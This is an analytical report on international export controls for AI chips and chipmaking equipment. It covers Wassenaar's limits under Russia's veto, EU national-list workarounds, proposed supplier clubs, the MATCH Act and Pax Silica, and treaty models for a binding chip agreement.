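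The list is more useful for chipmaking equipment. It covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, whose wavelength is 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government could therefore withhold a licence for China under existing rules. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the list covers them only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less. It defines this feature size as the wavelength multiplied by 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's best immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of 50 nanometres. The list therefore did not cover them, and the Dutch had to write a national rule for them in 2023.

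Later editions have not added the American threshold for AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page shows that the December 2025 edition was still current in late November 2026, and the chair's account of the 2025 changes does not mention AI chips or computers. When the EU added a threshold for AI chips to its own list in 2025, it relied on separate commitments by its member states, which it would not have needed if the Arrangement had already agreed on one.

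It is harder to establish whether the United States ever proposed its threshold to the other members. The published lists and statements record no such proposal, but members keep proposals confidential and publish only what they adopt.

### What did Russia block?

In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the members could still agree on controls for new chip technology. They added software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced processors now use, and two materials for chips that withstand high voltages and temperatures. After the invasion, most of the other members were arming Ukraine or imposing sanctions on Russia, but they still needed Russia's consent to add controls.

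The public evidence that Russia used its veto is indirect. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), a European Commission white paper from January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI has found that Russia vetoes new items in Wassenaar and two similar regimes, which supports those reports. But nobody has published a list of rejected proposals or the votes on them.

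The items that members have since controlled without consensus are the best clue to what was under discussion. They include quantum computers, chips with very high computing performance, and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. Some of these may never have come to a formal decision in Vienna, and another member may have objected to some of them.

Russia has a strong motive to block new controls. EU sanctions ban sales to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, and that list includes whatever the Arrangement agrees to control, so by approving a new item, Russia would extend the EU's embargo against itself.

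Members continue to work on matters unrelated to this conflict. The latest plenary with published results met on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated control list entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and members planned to meet again in Vienna that December.

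Many of the recent changes loosen controls. When the EU adopted the regimes' latest decisions in November 2026, the power limit for one common type of industrial laser doubled, and the limit for batteries rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A control on fast 8- and 9-bit signal converters that was on the 2022 list has since been removed. Members can still reach consensus to relax an outdated control, but not to add one that most of them want and that would hurt Russia or its partners.

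Russia's veto only partly explains why the Arrangement does not cover AI chips. The United States imposed its own AI chip rules in October 2022. It had little to gain from adding the chips to the Wassenaar control list, because its foreign direct product rule already applied to the foundries that make them. It did need partners to control chipmaking equipment, so it went directly to the two governments that mattered, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member of the Arrangement. Without Russia, the members would probably have agreed sooner on controls for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It is much less certain that the other 41 governments would have accepted an AI chip threshold in 2022, when most of them saw these chips as ordinary commercial goods.

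### The same controls without a common decision

Members can change their national control lists without the Arrangement's approval. From 2023, some began to adopt nearly identical controls on the blocked technologies, each under its own law. Spain went first, and France, the United Kingdom and Canada followed in 2024. The controls covered items such as quantum computers, equipment for very cold electronics and know-how for gate-all-around transistors.

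In September 2024 BIS gave other countries a reason to adopt matching controls. It required a licence to export a similar group of items from the United States to almost anywhere, but created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets American companies ship an item without a licence to a country whose own law has an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps a table of qualifying countries and items, and the first edition included Japan and the United Kingdom.

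This method needs no vote or treaty. A government that adopts the control gets easier trade with the United States, and one that refuses cannot stop others from doing so. But the governments make no joint commitment, and BIS can change the table or the items when it likes. The items did not include AI chips, so the exception gave no country a reason to copy the American rules for those chips.

The EU has gone further than any other group of members, in two steps. Its dual-use regulation already let a member state require licences for its own exports based on another member state's national control list. The European Commission collects these lists for that purpose and published a new compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Gaps remained because each state could choose whether to follow another's list.

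The second step put the blocked items on the common EU list, which binds all 27 states. The Commission can amend this list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted, and those had usually come from consensus in Vienna. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then added the items in a new series of entries, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes as a first for the annual update. The Union thus treated an agreement among some of the Arrangement's members as if it came from the Arrangement.

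The new entries included a control on chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The United States sets its main threshold at 4,800, but also covers data centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The EU adopted that second test in November 2026, after a further round of commitments in April.

Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip before the H100, has a TPP of about 4,990, which was below the EU's 2025 threshold. The 2026 entry covers it because its area of 826 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 6.04. The RTX 4090 graphics card has a TPP of about 5,300 and is even denser, but the new European entry applies only to chips designed for data centres. Exporters therefore don't need a licence under this entry to ship the card from Germany, although they do need one to ship it from the United States to China.

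So a threshold close to the American one is now law in 27 countries, though not through the Arrangement. This has only a modest effect on AI chips, because European companies make few of them and the EU rule contains no presumption of denial. National officials decide each application, and a general authorisation covers eligible exports to nine close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same update matters more for chipmaking equipment. It covers tools for coating and developing the light-sensitive layer in extreme ultraviolet lithography, inspecting the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and depositing thin films of molybdenum or ruthenium.

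In both years, the procedure took about six or seven months from the member states' commitments to the new rules, partly because the European Parliament and the Council have at least two months to object. The EU's first AI chip threshold came three years after the American one. The Commission evidently expects to use the procedure again. In July 2026 it asked, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

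### Is the Arrangement obsolete?

Lewis, a critic of the Wassenaar Arrangement, explains that its founders chose a "big tent" for political reasons and admitted states that did not make the technologies on the list. Malta and Luxembourg have the same veto as the Netherlands. Lewis thinks a smaller group would reach agreement more easily today. He also criticises the list's 1980s approach, which focuses on hardware and performance thresholds and handles software, research and other intangible goods poorly. It misses remote access to a data centre, for example, because the chips do not move.

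The defence of the Arrangement rests on its control lists rather than its meetings. Companies exporting from Canada, Britain or Germany face largely the same items under the same definitions, because governments have copied them from a common source. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks the entries that come from the Arrangement's sensitive lists, and Global Affairs Canada names the Wassenaar edition that the Canadian list incorporates. Even controls adopted outside the Arrangement use its categories. The EU's new AI chip entry is 3A501 and the American one is 3A090, and in both the 3 stands for the Arrangement's electronics category.

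Some states that never joined the Arrangement also draw on its lists. One is the United Arab Emirates, which is among the largest buyers of AI chips and has raised concerns about diversion. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) cites the Arrangement as a source and follows its categories. If the Arrangement had an entry for AI chips, these states would probably copy it into their own laws. Officials in Dubai could then stop an unlicensed re-export under UAE rules, which American officials cannot order them to do.

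The European workaround reaches fewer countries. Norway copies the EU list into its own law, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026), but most countries outside Europe do not routinely do so. Each would have to decide separately whether to adopt the new entries, and whether to use the American or the European version, since their thresholds differ.

On balance, the critics are right about the Arrangement's decision-making, and the defenders are right about the value of its control lists. Nothing suggests that Russia will agree to a control on AI chips while the war and the sanctions last, so governments that want one have to negotiate it elsewhere. They would still have good reason to stay in the Arrangement, because if they left they would lose a shared text that took decades to write and already covers extreme ultraviolet machines. They would also gain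 little by leaving, since members can already control more than the list requires.

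## What would a club of chip-producing countries agree on?

Countries that make AI chips or chipmaking equipment could set up a voluntary regime that excludes Russia. Former American officials and Washington researchers have proposed such a supplier club since 2022. Its members would gain most from common rules on equipment, because several of them make it and each can take an order that another refuses. Agreeing on AI chips would be harder, because most members buy them from the United States and have few of their own to withhold. No such club exists so far. Instead, the United States is trying a loose partnership called Pax Silica and pressure through a bill called the MATCH Act.

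### Four proposals

In May 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a Georgetown University researcher, called for a new regime. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the United States and its allies had jointly imposed export controls that went well beyond the lists of the old regimes. Until then, allied governments had mostly insisted that their laws did not allow such controls. Wolf and Weinstein took the joint controls as proof that governments could change those laws, and wanted to make the cooperation permanent before it faded.

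The proposed regime would cover more than chips. It would address China's drive to dominate key technologies, the merging of its civilian and military industries, and the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses, none of which the old regimes' mandates cover. Members would control exports to particular buyers and for particular uses, as well as exports of listed goods. In return, they would face fewer restrictions on trade with each other, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial rules.

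*Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford 2022) takes CoCom as its model. Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, considers CoCom arguably the most successful export control regime in history. He doubts that its success is fully repeatable against China, whose industry is already sophisticated and innovates on its own. He would keep the existing regimes and add small "sub-regimes" of like-minded states. The sub-regimes' rules would depend mainly on the destination. These rules would be strict for rivals, loose for friends, and adjustable for other countries according to how helpful each one was.

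Two other proposals focus on chips. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, which followed the first American chip rules in late 2022, recommends that members tell each other about exports in advance and coordinate their checks on buyers. Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" that starts with chipmaking equipment and later covers the rest of the supply chain.

| Proposal | Purpose | Members |
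|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Security, economic and human rights problems outside the old regimes' mandates | Technologically advanced democracies; core group left open |
| Ford | Keeping military advantage from rival great powers | For chips: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom |
| CSIS | Slowing China's advanced chip industry | Broader than Wassenaar, with Singapore, Israel and Taiwan |
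| Just Security | Keeping chipmaking equipment from China | The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan |

All four list Russia's power to block decisions among the faults of the existing regimes, but none proposes a voting rule for the new one. The rule might matter less than it seems in a small club of producers. A majority could vote to restrict ASML's immersion machines, but a voluntary regime could not make the Netherlands apply the decision. Limiting the veto would be more useful than abolishing it. If only the countries that make an item could block a control on it, a member that makes no memory could not stop the United States and South Korea from settling the rules for high-bandwidth memory between them.

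### The missile regime's categories, applied to chips

The missile regime bans exports of production facilities, applies a strong presumption of denial to Category I and leaves Category II to case-by-case review. No government has proposed treating chips this way, so this table is only an illustration. The two performance thresholds come from the American rules.

| Missile regime | Possible chip equivalent | Rule |
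|---|---|---|
| Production facilities | Extreme ultraviolet machines; complete plants for advanced chips | No exports |
| Category I | AI chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B300 | Strong presumption of denial |
| Category II | AI chips with a TPP from 4,800 to 21,000, such as the H200; memory and other components | Case-by-case review |

The first row carries over best, because a country with its own advanced foundry, like one with a missile factory, no longer has to buy the finished product. For extreme ultraviolet machines, the club would only have to write down the Dutch government's existing policy towards China. A ban on complete plants would be harder to apply, because a foundry's owner buys machines from suppliers in several countries and assembles the plant itself. Each member would therefore have to restrict its own share of the equipment.

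The missile regime puts rocket engines and guidance sets in Category I together with the missiles because a buyer who has them is close to having the weapon. By the same logic, high-bandwidth memory belongs with the leading chips rather than in Category II, because a country that could make its own processors would still need it.

A more serious problem with copying the missile regime is that allies are also customers. If the chip club treated members as strictly as outsiders, as the missile regime is supposed to, ASML could not sell its best machines to TSMC or Samsung, and the world would soon run short of the chips the club wanted to control. ASML earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe and sells its extreme ultraviolet machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

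The club would therefore need one rule for members and another for outsiders. CoCom eventually had such a rule, and Ford notes that members could trade with each other without licences if they adopted a common standard of licensing and enforcement. But licence-free trade inside a club also gives smugglers more places to buy, so every member would depend on the weakest member's customs service.

Under rules like the missile regime's, countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which are neither chip producers nor declared rivals, would face a strong presumption of denial for leading AI chips. American companies would lose much of their market, and those countries would have a strong reason to look for another supplier. The members could avoid this by applying the presumption only to named destinations, but the arrangement would then resemble CoCom more than the missile regime.

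A chip regime would also have to handle much larger quantities. Officials can study a request for a hundred large drones at length, but a single data centre may need more than 100,000 AI chips, so they would have to license customers, installations or yearly quantities instead of reviewing each chip. The regime would also need limits on quantity, which the missile categories lack, because the danger from chips depends on the total. A single missile above the threshold can deliver a nuclear warhead, while training a leading AI model takes far more than one H200.

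Finally, chip thresholds become outdated quickly. The missile regime has kept its thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres since 1987. The TPP at which American officials presumptively deny exports to China rose from 4,800 in October 2022 to 21,000 in January 2026, doubling about every 18 months. Much of that increase was a political choice, since President Trump had decided to allow the H200. But a club would face the same choice every year or two, and each time its members would in effect be deciding which Nvidia products China could buy. The definitions used in equipment controls change as well. BIS revised its definition of an advanced chip in December 2024 and again a month later, according to CSIS's 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

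Sharing export licence refusals would need the least adaptation. If the United States refused to license an etching machine for a Chinese plant, Japanese officials would know before Tokyo Electron received the same enquiry. Advance notice of exports, which CSIS recommended in 2022, would go further by letting members object before a sale.

### What allied laws allow

A club can only agree on rules that its members have the legal power to apply. The 2025 CSIS study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston compares American powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

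| Object of the control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes | Yes, including goods on no regime's list |
| Named buyers | Yes, through a blacklist called the Entity List | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; only sanctions in the EU |
| Particular uses | Includes production of advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
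| Services by the country's own citizens and firms | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

The first row was enough for the equipment controls of 2023. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had to ask its parliament for a new power. The Netherlands relied on an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law.

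The other rows show why the resulting rules were weaker than the American ones. Wolf told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese controls would leave Dutch and Japanese citizens free to support advanced chip production in China, and would not cover named companies. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore supply what their American competitors could not. South Korea and Taiwan have partly closed the gap in services with other laws. South Korea, for example, has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China.

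When CSIS published its study, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name. Taiwan did so in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list. Licensing policies also differ. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial for its equipment controls, so two members with identical lists could still reach opposite decisions on the same order.

Companies can avoid export controls by moving production abroad if the controls don't cover goods made there. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which largely defeated the purpose of the controls. A toolmaker in a club of six countries could likewise move production to a seventh. To prevent that, the members could admit more countries or adopt foreign direct product rules of their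 own, as Taiwan has promised to do in its trade agreement with the United States.

Allen and Goldston conclude that allies lag behind American policy because they lack willingness and enforcement staff as well as legal power. A club could adopt a common list of equipment fairly quickly, but common rules on buyers, uses and services would take longer because most members would need new laws first. Wolf and Weinstein recognised this and made such laws a condition of joining.

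### What each producer would lose

The Netherlands has the most to lose from further controls on lithography. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps all three companies ahead of Chinese toolmakers, whose share of the Chinese market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

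Since December 2024, the United States has claimed control over exports of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment from South Korea, though it could exempt the country if Seoul adopts equivalent rules. Joining a club could therefore give Seoul back some authority over these exports, but South Korean companies would not regain the sales. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China and need equipment for them. Taiwan would give up less, because American rules already stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers.

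How much the United States would lose on AI chips would depend on which chips the club restricted. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia has told investors to expect nothing from China and has stopped selling the H200 there.

Broad controls on equipment would also hurt industries in the club's own countries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it makes them with the same kinds of lithography machines. If the members withheld all these machines, carmakers in Germany and Japan would probably pay more for ordinary chips. The members therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow list, or licences that depend on which factory receives the machine.

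In one respect, a club would cost American companies less than controls the United States imposed alone. If a foreign machine falls under American controls only because it contains American parts, its maker has a reason to replace them. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that Chinese customers could find alternatives to several American tools in Japan and Europe. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt 2026), an opinion piece against the MATCH Act, cites the precedent of European satellites built without American parts to avoid American arms export rules. Under common rules, a toolmaker would gain nothing from such a redesign, because its own government would restrict the machine anyway.

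Chip-producing countries were also already taking sales from one another before the present controls. According to CSIS, when China started a programme to build its own chip industry in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive equipment while American officials were still discussing whether to license their own companies.

### The MATCH Act

Two bills that a House committee advanced in April 2026 would push the allies towards common rules. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to work with them on shared objectives for the whole chip supply chain, including the chemicals that factories use. The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would also set a deadline, with consequences for allies that miss it.

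The Senate version names Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory among the companies of concern. American diplomats would first try to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions on equipment for China, including immersion lithography machines. They would have 150 days after the bill became law, which could be extended by up to 90 days. If the talks failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself.

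American law already gives the department broad authority for this purpose. Under a December 2024 rule, the department claims control over certain foreign machines that contain any American chip, and it counts every chip made with American equipment as American. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively all chips. An ally could no longer avoid the controls by buying its electronics elsewhere.

The bill is close to passing. In early December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports that his was the last approval it needed to be included. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiators softened one provision so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas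 an earlier text would have banned such work outright.

The Netherlands, Germany and France have objected. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November. His ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complained that Washington wanted to stop sales of European machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there.

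Groothuis has a point, and it suggests a bargain. The same defence bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The United States could offer that ban as its contribution to a common agreement, and allies could give up machine sales in return. But the ban would not cover the H200, which the United States has allowed to be sold to China since January, and the MATCH Act does not require Washington to offer anything.

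James Lewis, the critic of Wassenaar, thinks the state of the alliances makes an agreement unlikely. In his article for CEPA, he argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, while the United States seems accommodating towards Moscow. He adds that Washington has spent a year disparaging NATO, the alliance on which Wassenaar was built, and now wants its members' help with China. He also contrasts the 150 days with the almost three years it took to negotiate Wassenaar. European governments have their own reasons to restrict China's access to technology, since its export policies threaten their industries, but Lewis thinks threats will not persuade them.

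The bill's supporters answer that cooperation has always needed some pressure. Just Security points out that in the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. On sovereignty, it argues that if an ally adopted equivalent controls, the United States would have no reason to apply the foreign direct product rule there, and China would have no extraterritorial rule to retaliate against. All toolmakers would then face the same restrictions.

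The precedent is weaker than it sounds. Congress passed the Battle Act after CoCom had been operating for more than a year, so the threat supported an existing agreement. Western Europe also depended heavily on American aid at the time, whereas today the United States needs ASML's machines for its own chip factories. The answer on sovereignty is only partly convincing, because a government that adopts a rule to avoid having it imposed has not chosen freely. Still, the Netherlands adopted its 2023 and 2024 controls under American pressure, so Lewis goes too far if he means that pressure cannot work.

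Judging by its speed in 2023, the Dutch government could extend its equipment list within the 240-day deadline. Controls on servicing or on named Chinese companies would probably take longer, since the Netherlands lacks the legal powers that the United States uses for them. The Commerce Department might therefore apply American law to an ally that was willing to cooperate but still waiting for its parliament to act.

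### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the closest existing thing to a chip club, though its members have not agreed on export controls. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to reduce dependence on suppliers that might use their position to coerce others. At the time, the State Department denied that it was meant to isolate any country, according to VOA.

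Membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026) listed the Netherlands, Germany, the European Union, India, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar among the participants. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. These include several large buyers and every important producer except China. Bean also reports criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and without binding commitments.

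On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today reprints the State Department's announcement and the full text. The signatories want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They define sensitive technologies to include goods, software, knowledge and means of production that could strengthen a hostile country's armed forces or spies, or let it put economic pressure on the signatories. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, networks and energy systems on which AI supply chains depend.

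The signatories affirm that protecting both "is a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department lists five proposed groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The text contains no binding trade restrictions. It has no control list, performance threshold or named target, and it does not oblige a signatory to refuse a sale or consult the others about one. The closest it comes to export controls is a reference to cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. The working groups may add substance later. Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat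 in San Francisco* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, home to ASML, Zeiss and TSMC respectively, did not sign. Only three of the six countries proposed in Just Security as members of a CoCom 2.0 did. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten signatories. The article also raises questions about how the United States would finance and monitor two related plans, a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

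The current group is better placed to address diversion than backfilling. It lacks the suppliers whose agreement would keep equipment orders from moving between countries. But AI chips pass through Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so both governments could help trace them. The planned work on security hubs could lead to shared shipping records or joint checks if the governments choose.

Signing the declaration did not ease American controls on Singapore. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports that BIS issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, the day after the ceremony, with the new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries. Wolf and Weinstein had wanted to reward members by exempting their exports from most such rules. Singapore's government can still hope to earn easier terms through good enforcement, but the declaration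 doesn't promise them.

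## What would a binding treaty on AI chips contain?

A binding treaty on AI chips would limit who may receive the chips, impose duties on recipient countries, and give governments a reason to accept those duties. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Most are modeled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which restrict trade with countries that refuse inspections. The drafts differ most on China's role. One would probably exclude China, while another would have it run the treaty with the United States.

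### How existing treaties make joining worthwhile

Unlike a supplier club, a treaty can include buyers, but they will expect something in return, which several treaties provide through their trade rules. To use invented figures, suppose that buying a controlled product abroad is worth 10 to a country, and that the treaty's duties, such as admitting inspectors, impose a burden of 3. If members make a share *p* of the world's supply and sell none of it to outsiders, the country loses 10*p* by staying out, so it gains from joining once *p* exceeds 0.3. If members sell to outsiders on normal terms, the country loses nothing by staying out and has no commercial reason to join.

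The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 applies this principle to nuclear technology. Countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members gave up the right to build any and accepted safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III(2) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce or process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. In return, Article IV gives members a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

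Article III(2) covers what the seller supplies but not what else the buyer owns. India, which never joined the treaty, could therefore import reactors under safeguards while running others without inspection. Exporters dealt with this gap through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary regime they founded after India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992 its members agreed to supply only countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, though in 2008 they made an exception for India.

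A chip treaty could copy this division of work. The treaty would state the principle, and a smaller group of suppliers would keep the technical list and revise it without new ratification. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus, and both Russia and China belong to it, so a chip group modeled on it could deadlock as the Wassenaar Arrangement has.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few peaceful uses that armies have used as weapons or that pose a similar risk. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide to export rules, explains that members may transfer these chemicals only to other members. The same rule has applied since 2000 to Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses. Buyers in non-member countries can still get Schedule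 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, if their government certifies that the use is peaceful.

These rules gave companies a reason to support membership. American chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to approve the Convention in 1997, partly because they stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out. AI chips resemble the Schedule 3 chemicals because they have many civilian uses, but the draft chip treaties would mostly treat them as strictly as Schedule 1 chemicals.

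The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the broadest trade ban. *Article 4*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, bars members from trading the chemicals with non-members. It also required members to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. A country outside the Protocol therefore lost both suppliers and customers. The original wording of *Article 4* already banned imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, so governments knew the consequences of staying out before they decided whether to join.

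Every UN member has since joined. The trade ban was only one reason. Poorer countries also received money and later deadlines, and chemical companies found substitutes. A chip treaty could offer money and later deadlines too, but nobody has a substitute for AI chips.

Some of the Protocol's rules would still be useful in a chip treaty. A non-member can trade like a member if the members find that it complies with the rules. A chip treaty could use such a clause for Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties because few governments recognise it as a state. If members of the Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can also tighten the deadlines for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without ratification. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, needs the approval of most members, including every recognised nuclear power, and its members have never amended it. American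 officials revised the old computer thresholds seven times in eight years, so a chip treaty would need something closer to the Montreal method.

The Protocol's history also contains two warnings. Smugglers built up a black market in the banned chemicals, and in 1997 members agreed to add the compulsory import and export licences described in the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Members had also promised to examine whether they could ban goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but in 1993 they concluded that such a ban was not feasible. A chip treaty would face the same problem with AI services, because a customer cannot tell from a model's answers which chips its developer used.

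The Arms Trade Treaty is binding but has neither inspectors nor a penalty for staying out. The United Nations' legal history, *Arms Trade Treaty*, calls the treaty the first binding agreement negotiated in the UN on common standards for transfers of conventional weapons. Before each export, a government must assess how the buyer will use the weapons, particularly whether they would help commit genocide, war crimes or serious human rights abuses, according to *About the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)* by Control Arms, the campaign that promoted the treaty. Two conferences failed to reach consensus on the text, so the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote on 2 April 2013. It took effect on 24 December 2014, according to the WTO's *Arms Trade Treaty*.

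Members of the Arms Trade Treaty apply the same rules to buyers inside and outside the treaty, so an importer gains little by joining. Exporters also lose nothing by staying out. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. A chip treaty modelled on it would add little to existing licence reviews, because the government that wants the sale would also judge its risks.

| Treaty | Sales to non-members | Who checks |
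|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Only if the material comes under safeguards | IAEA inspectors, in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None for Schedules 1 and 2; a government certificate for Schedule 3 | The Convention's own inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | None, unless members find that the outsider complies | Members, from each other's reports |
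| Arms Trade Treaty | Same rules as for members | The exporting government |

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applies the nuclear model most directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would set safety rules and check compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of leading AI chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's rules, though a country could regain access by complying later.

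The treaty's rules would mainly cover what governments require of AI developers at home. Companies would have to report their largest training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and let independent experts test them. Belfield compares his condition for chip exports with Article III of the NPT, but his is stricter because exports would depend on how the buying country regulates all its advanced AI work. This makes it more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule than the text of the NPT.

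He expects the agreement to grow out of today's export controls in four phases:

1. Each leading chip receives a unique identity, and companies report every sale or transfer to a common registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for a start.
2. The registry becomes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If someone diverts a chip, the last recorded holder answers for it. Auditors visit suppliers and data centres at random.
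3. Members require security features in the chips themselves. These might confirm where a chip is, limit how many others it can work with, or let the authorities switch it off from a distance.
4. Members withhold leading chips from countries outside the agency's safety regime.

The first three phases would help both to deny chips to a rival and to limit dangerous AI, and governments could stop there. Only the last phase would change who gets the chips, because access would then depend on a country's safety rules as well as its relations with Washington.

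Belfield argues that this could work because there are so few suppliers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. If the main producing countries joined, *p* in the earlier calculation would be close to 1, and a country that wanted leading chips would have almost no other source. The agreement would also affect little ordinary trade, because leading AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

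Another source of leverage is that buyers can't rely on a stockpile for long. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a developer without a steady supply soon falls behind its competitors. Withholding future chips would therefore pressure even a country that already has many.

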